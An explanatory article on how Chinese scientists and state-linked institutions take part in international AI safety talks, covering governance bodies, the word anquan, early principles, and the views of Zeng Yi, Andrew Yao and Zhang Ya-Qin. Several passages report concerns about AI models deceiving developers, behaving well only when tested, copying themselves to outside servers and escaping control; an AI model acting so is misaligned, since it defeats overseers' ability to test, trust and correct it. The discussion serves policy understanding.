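# Chinese scientists and institutions in international AI safety dialogue

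## Who takes part, who governs AI in China, and the basic terms

Chinese scientists and research institutions take part in international discussions about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They meet foreign colleagues at closed workshops and public conferences, sign joint statements with them, and publish their own methods for testing AI systems. The group is small, and most of its members work at universities, laboratories and think tanks that the Chinese state owns or largely funds. The main exception is Concordia AI, a privately run organisation in Beijing.

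*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) argues that China and the United States, which are among the leaders in building powerful AI, are unlikely to start sharing safety knowledge unprompted because their relations are so strained. A Chinese professor at a workshop may therefore be one of the few people from whom foreigners can learn what worries experts in China. How much weight the professor's words deserve depends a good deal on the professor's position in the Chinese system and on what the Chinese word for "safety" means.

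### The risks under discussion

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The set changes with every major release, so a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one today. A related Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is hard to translate because it literally means general-purpose AI but can also mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually implies a far more advanced system. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of government-linked Chinese bodies, notes this ambiguity. A Chinese plan to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng* may therefore be about useful chatbots or about something much more ambitious.

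Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or beyond. Such harm could come from misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help make a biological weapon, or from loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A system would need particular abilities to escape human control, and testers can look for them in advance. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives two examples: skill at persuading people and a model's ability to copy itself onto servers outside its developer's control.

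China's national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, also uses these categories. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, covers loss of control as well as misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Asia Society's July 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, calls the framework the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks.

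### Track II and Track 1.5

A Track II dialogue is a policy meeting between people from different countries who hold no government office. Some advise officials, but they speak for themselves and cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. Officials also attend Track 1.5 meetings, but in a private capacity, so they can listen and try out ideas without stating a government position. Formal talks between governments are Track 1. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought senior Chinese and foreign scientists together since October 2023, are Track II. Some expert bodies have closer ties to governments. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio (2026), has an advisory panel nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations, including China.

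Governments themselves have talked little about AI. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, direct engagement on AI safety stayed frozen for two years.

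Scientists can keep meeting through such a gap because their meetings bind nobody. They also know things that diplomats do not, such as how to test a model for a dangerous ability. Guest and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where international networks of experts seem to have helped governments cooperate. They also warn that officials may see such meetings as unauthorized diplomacy, and that participants can damage their standing at home if they appear too friendly with a rival.

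Participants from Chinese institutions will, on average, have closer government connections than American participants. Guest and colleagues found a precedent in the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, where Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. Such connections may limit what a Chinese participant can say, but they are also part of the reason to invite that person, since someone with good connections has a better chance of getting a message to decision-makers at home.

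### How the participants are tied to the state

Many of the best-known participants work at public universities, above all Tsinghua University in Beijing. The state funds these universities. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* quotes Fedasiuk and colleagues, who concluded that the Communist Party also has extensive control over "university administration, staffing, and research priorities". At the top universities, including Tsinghua, the Party's central leadership chooses both the president and the university's Party secretary. Individual professors are further removed from the Party leadership, though how far varies from person to person.

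State-backed laboratories are a different sort of place, because they build AI models as well as studying the risks. Their money comes largely from cities and provinces:

- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) receives funds from the Beijing city government and the science ministry.
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory receives funds from the Shanghai city government, and possibly from the central government too.
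- Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has the backing of that city and of Guangdong province.

Governments fund these laboratories mainly to advance Chinese AI, and safety research has developed alongside that work. Less is publicly known about who picks the directors, but they need not come from the civil service. The Shanghai laboratory's first director had founded SenseTime, a large computer-vision company, and his successor was a longtime IBM researcher. Some of the laboratories are awkward partners for foreigners. Peng Cheng formally collaborates with a Chinese military university, and in 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology.

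Think tanks inside ministries are even closer to government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to the industry ministry, which appoints its leaders and uses its research. CAICT has tested AI products for outside companies since 2018 and runs a large industry alliance, so the ministry can also reach businesses through it. Listeners abroad can fairly assume that what CAICT staff tell them would not surprise the ministry.

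TC260, a committee within China's national standards body, works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and AI services. Like other standards committees, it employs few people of its own. Its experts keep their jobs in companies, universities and state institutes, so a scientist can belong to both the committee and a laboratory. Its documents are mostly voluntary on paper, but they can matter a great deal in practice. Ng explained in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, that developers must assess the safety of their own generative AI services when they register them, and that the requirements largely follow a TC260 text.

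Concordia AI fits none of these types. Ng, who works there, describes it as a "Beijing based social enterprise" for AI safety and governance. It is privately run, and no ministry or city government sponsors it. It therefore has more freedom than CAICT to choose its subjects, but it works under the same laws as everyone else in Beijing, and much of its work depends on the goodwill of state institutions.

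### Who decides

China has no single authority for AI. Party bodies set the direction, and government ministries and agencies, each with its own interests, carry it out.

| Body | Its interest in AI |
|---|---|
| Party centre: the Politburo Standing Committee and the Party's central commissions | Overall direction, with economic growth, national security and the Party's own hold on power all in view |
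| State Council (the cabinet) | National plans and the coordination of ministries |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Control of online content, algorithms and data; clearance of generative AI services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research funding and innovation policy |
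| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, computing infrastructure and data policy |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Intelligence work and threats to state security |

The police ministry and the military also have a stake in AI governance, and the agencies' responsibilities overlap. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions jointly issued final rules on ethics review and services for AI, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The planning agency, which focuses mainly on growth, called in its 2026 work report for progress on AI legislation and for a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

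The CAC has the most control over AI products. It must review a generative AI service before a company can offer it to the public. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds, the CAC would probably be the body to do it. The CAC is also the country's chief online censor. Its head is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department and runs the office of the Party commission that oversees the CAC, so it is hard to separate Party from government here.

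The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international AI talks, but it has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the agencies in the table. It relies on outside experts, many of them at Tsinghua. According to Asia Society, the people who know how to test a frontier model have no authority to make decisions about it, and the bodies with that authority lack the specialised skill. The United States has much the same problem. Asia Society still considers mistrust and rivalry fundamental to the slow progress, but this gap between expertise and authority helps explain why a promise between two presidents can achieve so little. It also means that a Chinese scientist's agreement does not secure the support of the CAC or the security services.

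### *Anquan*: safety and security in one word

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, the prevention of accidents, and security, protection against enemies. In Chinese official usage, those enemies include threats to the political order. Translators who want to leave the meaning open write "safety/security".

The term *anquan* can be ambiguous in official documents. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets long-term strategy, and resolved to "establish a supervision system for AI *anquan*" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). This could mean stopping AI systems from failing or escaping human control, keeping AI from spreading forbidden ideas, or keeping foreign powers from exploiting it.

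The context supports both readings. Ng noted that the official study materials, which Xi co-edited, call for forward-looking prevention and refer favourably to the international AI safety summits and to some American AI safety standards. These points favour the engineer's reading. The same materials treat AI as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, a list with items that support each reading. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has studied a related Party formula that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". He found that it historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology, and much less to whether the systems themselves work safely.

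BAAI runs a public platform for evaluating AI models, FlagEval, whose "safety and values" category mixes technical safety with political criteria. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recorded in 2024 that the category covers whether a model produces material that could be used in a cyberattack and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. A high score could reflect either quality, so a foreign reader could learn little about technical safety from the total alone.

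The political meaning still dominates among regulators. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, found that the authorities focused mainly on information security and content rules, and less on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* from Human Rights in China (HRIC) cites research showing that technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

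But Xi Jinping has also invoked the other meaning. At the same conference, he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on extreme AI risk. "Loss of control" is unlikely to mean censorship, but Xi also spoke of the need to "strengthen the line of security", which is again ambiguous. The safest way to interpret *anquan* in any Chinese document is to look at which dangers the text lists beside it.

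### Turning points, 2017 to 2026

- July 2017: The State Council publishes China's first dedicated AI strategy, with the aim of making the country the world's main AI innovation centre by 2030.
- May 2019: BAAI, universities and an industry body release the Beijing AI Principles.
- October 2023: Chinese and foreign scientists hold the first IDAIS meeting, at Ditchley Park in England.
- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
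- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, in Geneva.
- July 2024: The Third Plenum calls for a supervision system for AI *anquan*.
- February 2025: Chinese institutions launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in the words of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) "China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes", the government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI elsewhere.
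- May 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue.
- July 2026: Xi attends WAIC for the first time, and a World AI Cooperation Organization starts there with 29 founding countries, as Thome reported in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026).
- September 2026: China and the United States agree on a channel for AI incidents and a further round of dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).
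- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, by the US Treasury Secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

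## The first principles and joint statements, 2017 to 2023

Chinese scientists were writing about the dangers of very advanced AI several years before China had an institution for discussing them with foreigners. They mostly wrote nonbinding statements of principle. Many of the people who drafted and signed these statements still speak for China in AI safety talks, so their early wording is worth examining.

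### The 2017 plan

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is mainly about growth and national strength. It sets a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030 and calls for wider military use of AI. The State Council listed risks to jobs, privacy, law and international relations, and wanted AI to remain "safe, reliable, and controllable". The plan fits Sheehan's finding that this phrase historically referred mainly to national security, since its passage on supervising AI *anquan* begins with the effects of AI on "national security and secrecy protection". The passage also names employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one.

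In one clause, the State Council promised that China would take an active part in the global governance of AI and study shared problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The clause does not define "robot alienation", which probably refers to machines that turn away from the purposes people built them for. If so, the government had already named something like loss of control in 2017, though only as a research topic.

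In the plan, the State Council also ordered the creation of an AI strategy advisory committee and promised support for think tanks. It wanted the first ethical norms by 2020, and the first AI laws and a capacity to assess AI *anquan* by 2025. Scientists who wrote about AI ethics after 2017 were therefore helping to carry out official policy, whatever their private worries.

### Three texts compared

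Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI, led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. BAAI released them on 25 May 2019 with the endorsement of Tsinghua University, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also endorsed them, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*.

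With the Beijing AI Principles, China was joining a trend. Google had published its own principles a year earlier, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had done so that same week, according to the timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019). Zeng wanted foreigners to read the Beijing text, and in Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), he described it as a sign of "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society".

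Three weeks later a more official group published its own list, the Governance Principles. The science ministry had set up this expert committee in March 2019 to recommend policy and look for areas of international cooperation. New America's *Translation* (2019) names its seven members. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, was the chairman, and Zeng was a member. So was Huang Tiejun of Peking University, later BAAI's dean. Two others came from the companies JD.com and Megvii. The same committee issued the Ethical Norms in September 2021. (Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led work on yet another set of principles in 2019.)

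| | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Governance Principles, June 2019 | Ethical Norms, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | A group led by Zeng Yi; BAAI led the release | The science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue Lan | The same committee |
| Long-term risk | Encourage continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Research "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" | Study "potential risks" as AI develops, monitor them and set up early warning |
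| Human control | Make systems more controllable; respect human autonomy | Make systems more controllable and open to audit and supervision | Keep AI under human control at all times; people may suspend a system whenever they choose |
| Other countries | Cooperate across regions to avoid a "malicious AI race" | Hold international dialogue, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices" | Encourage cross-border exchange and widely accepted standards |
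| Brake on regulation | Match rules to the state of the technology, so as not to hinder proper use | Promote innovation while looking for risks and resolving them | Neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks |

The clauses on long-term risk became vaguer as the texts became more official. Zeng's group named AGI and superintelligence in 2019, when many AI researchers worldwide would have found the subject eccentric. The ministry's committee used neither term, although Zeng was a member. The committee may have needed wording that officials and companies could accept.

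The clauses on control became stronger. The 2021 demand that AI always stay under human control is the firmest sentence in any of the three texts. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats it as the first significant sign of concern about catastrophic risk in Chinese policy. That reading may be too generous, because the same clause gives people the right to refuse an AI service and to break off an interaction with it, which is ordinary consumer protection. Its drafters could as easily have been worried about customer-service chatbots as about superintelligence.

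The English wording also varies. The translation by Zeng's institute in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses "meaningful human control", a phrase familiar from debates about autonomous weapons. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses only "human control". CSET also notes that the committee neither explained how the norms would be enforced nor mentioned any punishment for breaking them.

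### Zeng Yi at the United Nations and in Beijing

Zeng had been looking for foreign partners for some time. In June 2019 he told China Daily that it was "crucial for China to be a part of the conversation", and in 2020 he co-wrote an article on overcoming cultural barriers to cooperation in AI ethics. By 2023 he was co-director of a China–UK research centre, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become runaway horse*.

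On 18 July 2023 Zeng briefed the UN Security Council at its first formal meeting on AI, which Britain chaired. The other outside expert was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Zeng introduced his remarks as "my personal view", according to the official record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

He argued that today's AI has no real understanding, so people should never let it replace human decisions. But he also warned that both near-term and long-term AI could cause human extinction. In the near term, he said, an AI system might exploit human weaknesses without knowing what death means. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and finding a solution may take decades. He asked the Council to consider a working group on AI, and wanted humans always to make the final decision on using nuclear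 weapons.

Zeng's worry about superintelligence is partly moral. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote him as saying that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. He asked why it should be kind to people if they cannot be kind to other forms of life. He concluded that the main obstacle to coexistence "lies in humans, not AI".

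China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke at the same meeting. Both he and Zeng insisted on human control and wanted the UN to have a central role. Zhang said that humans must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". But he did not mention extinction, and the threat to peace he singled out was misuse by terrorists or extremists. Unlike Zeng, he also accused certain developed countries of seeking "technological hegemony" and building exclusive clubs.

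Zeng had gone beyond the official position without contradicting it, and the authorities do not seem to have minded. According to a note on his institute's copy of the speech, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), the state-run Global Times published it the next day. The text there includes the warning about extinction.

At the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced that he was setting up a high-level advisory body on AI, and Zeng became a member. That October, Zeng and Bengio signed an open letter calling for an AI safety treaty, according to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). Zeng later served on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report.

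In China, Zeng turned to building institutions. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and he came to lead the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI. Singer and colleagues compare it to an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing, and report that it seems to test Chinese models for safety. It was one of several new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai when groups appeared to be competing to become China's national institute. The government eventually backed a network, CnAISDA, rather than a single group, and Zeng helped build it. In mid-2025 he was running the Beijing institute and still sat on the science ministry's committee.

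### BAAI as a host

Experts like Zeng were unusual for most of this period, though some leading Chinese experts had voiced worries about advanced AI as early as 2016, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, Concordia AI's summary of a 2023 study. The release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 drew more academics into the discussion. Even then, neither WAIC nor BAAI's annual conference, the country's top two AI gatherings, held a session dedicated to the subject.

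On 10 June 2023, BAAI's conference held a full day on AI safety and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Concordia AI co-hosted the day and described it in *AI Safety in China #1*. Speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Chinese universities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for cooperation with China and asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained why he now expected superintelligence sooner than he once had. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua discussed how countries might cooperate before an arms race over AGI began.

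Huang Tiejun, by then BAAI's dean, said it would be hard for humans to control something more intelligent than themselves. He thought people knew so little about building safe AI that the discussion could not be closed. Huang was speaking as the head of a state-backed laboratory that itself develops large models.

BAAI could bring these people together because it had official backing and a technical reputation. It hosted a similar exchange in June 2024, when comments by the American physicist Max Tegmark prompted several Chinese panellists to speak favourably of creating a Chinese AI safety institute.

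### The one-sentence statement on extinction

At the end of May 2023, less than two weeks before the BAAI forum, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for experts to sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 370 people signed at the start, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

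TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese signatories, Zeng and the Tsinghua scientists Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan. The displayed list also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and a longer version that the Center for AI Safety displayed in 2024 adds one researcher each from the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance.

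The names on display do not include Yao, Xue Lan or Huang Tiejun, though the full list is longer. They also do not include the head of any large Chinese AI developer, whereas several American chief executives signed. Little can be inferred from these absences, since Robin Li, the head of Baidu, had called for preventing the loss of control of advanced AI in a speech in Beijing only days earlier. That October, Yao and Xue put their names to a much longer warning by 24 experts, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". It raises the possibility of human extinction and calls for governments to test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

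Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* lists four Chinese co-authors of that article: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. Xue and Gao belonged to the science ministry's committee. Counting Zeng, three of the committee's seven members had signed a text about extinction by the end of 2023. The committee only gives advice, but the ministry almost certainly knew of the argument.

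### Bletchley

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Whether to invite China had been in dispute since the summer. Concordia AI publicly argued for an invitation. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, later told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation, that the risks would probably require international cooperation and that he thought a shared statement was achievable. Former prime minister Liz Truss asked Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak's government judged that a summit on worldwide risks needed China's participation.

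China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening session. He called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say. He also referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent also sent people, and Tse attended for Concordia AI. Some of China's best-known computer scientists had met foreign colleagues shortly before, at the first IDAIS meeting.

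Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. It acknowledges that the most capable AI models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. It also identifies problems of control as a source of risk and supports an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but it sets no limits on what the signatories can build. Sunak said afterwards that he was pleased China had come and had "ended up signing the same communique that everyone else did", though his critics could answer that such a general text was easy to sign.

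### China at the end of 2023

The Chinese government had now endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm from AI, which went well beyond "robot alienation". Technical work was also growing. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted an average of six Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety from spring to autumn 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six months.

The science ministry had also moved from voluntary norms to mandatory ethics review. Together with nine other departments, it issued rules that took effect on 1 December 2023. Institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields had to set up a review committee of at least seven people. Outside experts also had to review some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety, before development began. Concordia AI saw potential in the system but cautioned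 that its importance would depend on how strictly officials enforced it.

The rules for AI products had changed much less. The CAC's measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, did not address extreme risks, and the regulators had dropped some of the strictest demands from their draft. In October TC260 circulated a draft standard for checking generative AI services. A developer would put 1,000 test questions to its model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers would have to pass. The checks covered forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. They did not cover whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon.

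Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at Bletchley, but Wasil and Durgin found in 2024 that China had not announced plans for one. Foreigners who wanted to discuss frontier model testing with Chinese counterparts still depended largely on individual scientists and their universities and laboratories.

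## Tsinghua's computer scientists: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both professors at Tsinghua University, were two of the scientists foreign researchers depended on. In October 2023 they started the IDAIS meetings with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and they have since signed many international statements on AI risk. Yao is a theorist, while Zhang spent most of his career in industry, and their worries about AI differ accordingly.

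### Why they carry weight

Yao comes from Shanghai and moved to the United States in 1967. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how efficiently. He is still the only Chinese winner, according to Jin (2025) in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He returned to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China.

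Much of Yao's influence comes through his students. At Tsinghua he created the "Yao Class", a very selective undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded leading AI startups. The programme belongs to the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), where he is dean. He is also dean of the university's newer College of AI and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. He helped build CnAISDA as well.

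In 2024 Xi Jinping replied to Yao in a public letter that praised his scientific work, according to Singer and colleagues. Officials would probably find it awkward to dismiss a scientist whom Xi had just praised, although Xi was not endorsing Yao's views on AI risk. Sheehan adds that senior academics often have a stronger voice in Chinese policy discussions than in American ones, where technology executives tend to dominate.

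Zhang is one of the few Chinese academics who have also run a large technology business. He headed Microsoft's research lab in Beijing and later became president of Baidu, the search company that also builds AI models and driverless cars. He then founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which works on robots, driverless vehicles, connected devices, and AI for medicine. He tells companies to spend more on safety, and they know he has managed budgets like theirs.

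### Yao: machines that nobody can prove safe

Yao began to mention AI safety in public around 2020, and Sheehan found that he spoke about it more often and more urgently from 2023. He gave his bluntest warning at WAIC in Shanghai in July 2024. He said people had suddenly learned how to make a species "many, many, times more powerful than we are" and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In the full passage, which Singer and colleagues quote, Yao gives two possible causes of destruction, the nature of the computer itself and malicious people.

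The warning was conditional, since Yao was arguing for action. At the same conference, he said that AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage (Sun, 2024, *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*). He found growing computing power frightening because nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough of it. He wanted lawyers and economists to work on the problem alongside scientists and governments.

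Other senior Chinese scientists were calmer. Wen Gao, who directs another major laboratory, told the conference that AGI was a distant possibility. Yao and Zhou Bowen, the new director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety.

A year later Yao had a more specific worry. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said in June 2025, in a remark that MIRI quotes. A month later he signed the statement from the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, which says that AI is approaching human intelligence and may surpass it, and that some existing systems already deceive their developers. According to the statement, a system more intelligent than people might therefore escape their control, or criminals might use it, with catastrophic results. Gu (2025) summarised this reasoning for the Chinese news site Huanqiu in *"AI教父"辛顿,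 姚期智等科学家*.

Deception is a major concern because developers judge a model largely by testing it. If a model can detect a test and behave well only during it, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

Yao, who won his prize for work in theory, told Jin that month that AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, comes with no theoretical guarantees. A computer scientist can often prove that a conventional algorithm always gives a correct answer, or work out how wrong it can be. Nobody can yet do this for a large AI model, whose behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of data.

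It is also easier to defend than the prediction of elimination. The *International AI Safety Report*, in its second update in November 2025, likewise found that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm. But a system without a proof of safety may still be safe, and Yao has not given a probability of disaster. The weakest step in the argument is from deception in today's models to an escape by future ones, because it depends on how quickly safety methods improve.

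### Zhang: risk that grows as AI spreads

Zhang set out his views in two Chinese texts in 2024. Tsinghua AIR published one, and the other, *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI") (Zhang 2024), is dated 6 June.

In the AIR text, Zhang describes three risks. One is false information, such as the imitations of Joe Biden and Donald Trump that people had already made during the American election campaign. Another arises when AI moves from screens into physical machines and living bodies. A model that steers cars, helps run a power grid or connects to a human brain can do great damage if it gets out of control or bad people misuse it. Zhang expects this risk to grow exponentially as finance, the military and other decision-makers come to rely on large models.

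The third is existential risk, which he compares to nuclear weapons and pandemics, as did the Center for AI Safety statement he signed in 2023. He says much less about how such a catastrophe would happen than he does about the other two risks.

His remedies are those of an engineer and former manager:

- **Grading.** Ordinary models need little supervision, but frontier ones need limits on where they are used, as well as formal evaluation. His example of a model that needs regulation is Sora, OpenAI's video generator.
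- **Labels.** People should be able to tell AI-generated content apart, as they can with advertisements.
- **Ownership.** Every robot or AI agent should belong to a person or company that is answerable for what it does.
- **Money.** Companies, state foundations and research institutes should put at least 10 per cent of what they invest in large models into research on the risks.
- **Red lines.** No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or improperly increase its own power.

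Zhang also calls for compulsory registration of models above a certain level of ability, and for the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies. He had already made both demands to foreigners before presenting them to Chinese readers in the AIR text. The AIR text repeats the Chinese version of the first IDAIS statement almost word for word on these points, as shown by a comparison with *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

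Zhang did soften the IDAIS proposals, though. He left out the signatories' calls for outside auditors to check frontier developers and for governments to monitor large data centres. They had also asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, compared with his 10 per cent, although the two figures do not measure quite the same spending. He may have thought a third unrealistic. Elsewhere in the same text he points out that large models cost so much to run that even Microsoft and Google had not yet made a profit on them.

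### Where the two differ

Yao and Zhang differ most clearly on when AGI will arrive. In the AIR text, Zhang put it perhaps ten or even twenty years away, and in June 2024 he narrowed this to 15 to 20 years. He expected AI to match people at language, images and sound within five years, at working in the physical world within ten, and at tasks involving living bodies within twenty. Yao has given no such timeline, but he told Jin in July 2025 that AGI was arriving faster than anticipated. Zhang's forecast was a year old by then, so some of the difference may only reflect rapid progress in the meantime.

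Yao and Zhang also worry about different dangers. Yao worries mainly about the machine itself, which may become more intelligent than people before anyone knows how to guarantee its behaviour. Zhang pays more attention to what people connect the machine to, and his approach is to set a safety standard for each use. For example, he wanted driverless cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. Such standards suit cars better than a system that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

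Zhang is the more optimistic of the two. He expects humans and machines to merge in some form within 50 to 100 years, and wants researchers to build a "kind" AI that exceeds human intelligence and shares human values. Yao also expects benefits, and told Jin that people everywhere could live better as long as AI is governed well. He has proposed far fewer concrete rules than Zhang, and mainly calls for more safety research and cooperation between countries.

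### What they have signed

Signing an IDAIS statement meant publicly supporting a list of demands, most of them addressed to governments and AI developers, and did not oblige signatories to do anything themselves.

| Meeting | What the signatories said or asked for | Chinese signatories include |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Register powerful models, audit their developers, and shut down any system that crosses a red line | Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI |
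| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI that copies or improves itself unaided, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | The same four, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, and people from Zhipu AI, ByteDance and RealAI |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify them | Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, and researchers from Zhipu AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
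| Shanghai, July 2025 | Keep advanced AI aligned and under human control | Yao, Fu Ying |
| London, 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, Zhang |

The first statement described the gravest danger, warning that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". At Venice the signatories called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits from it, and asked governments to protect cooperation on it despite their rivalry. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reported this to Chinese readers in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

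By the London meeting the concern was much more immediate. The signatories warned that within a year non-state actors with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage today. They expected biological misuse to follow soon after, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They treated the cyber threat as a warning of worse problems, including loss of control. The cyberattack prediction is easier to check than most of what the two men have said, because the year will soon be over.

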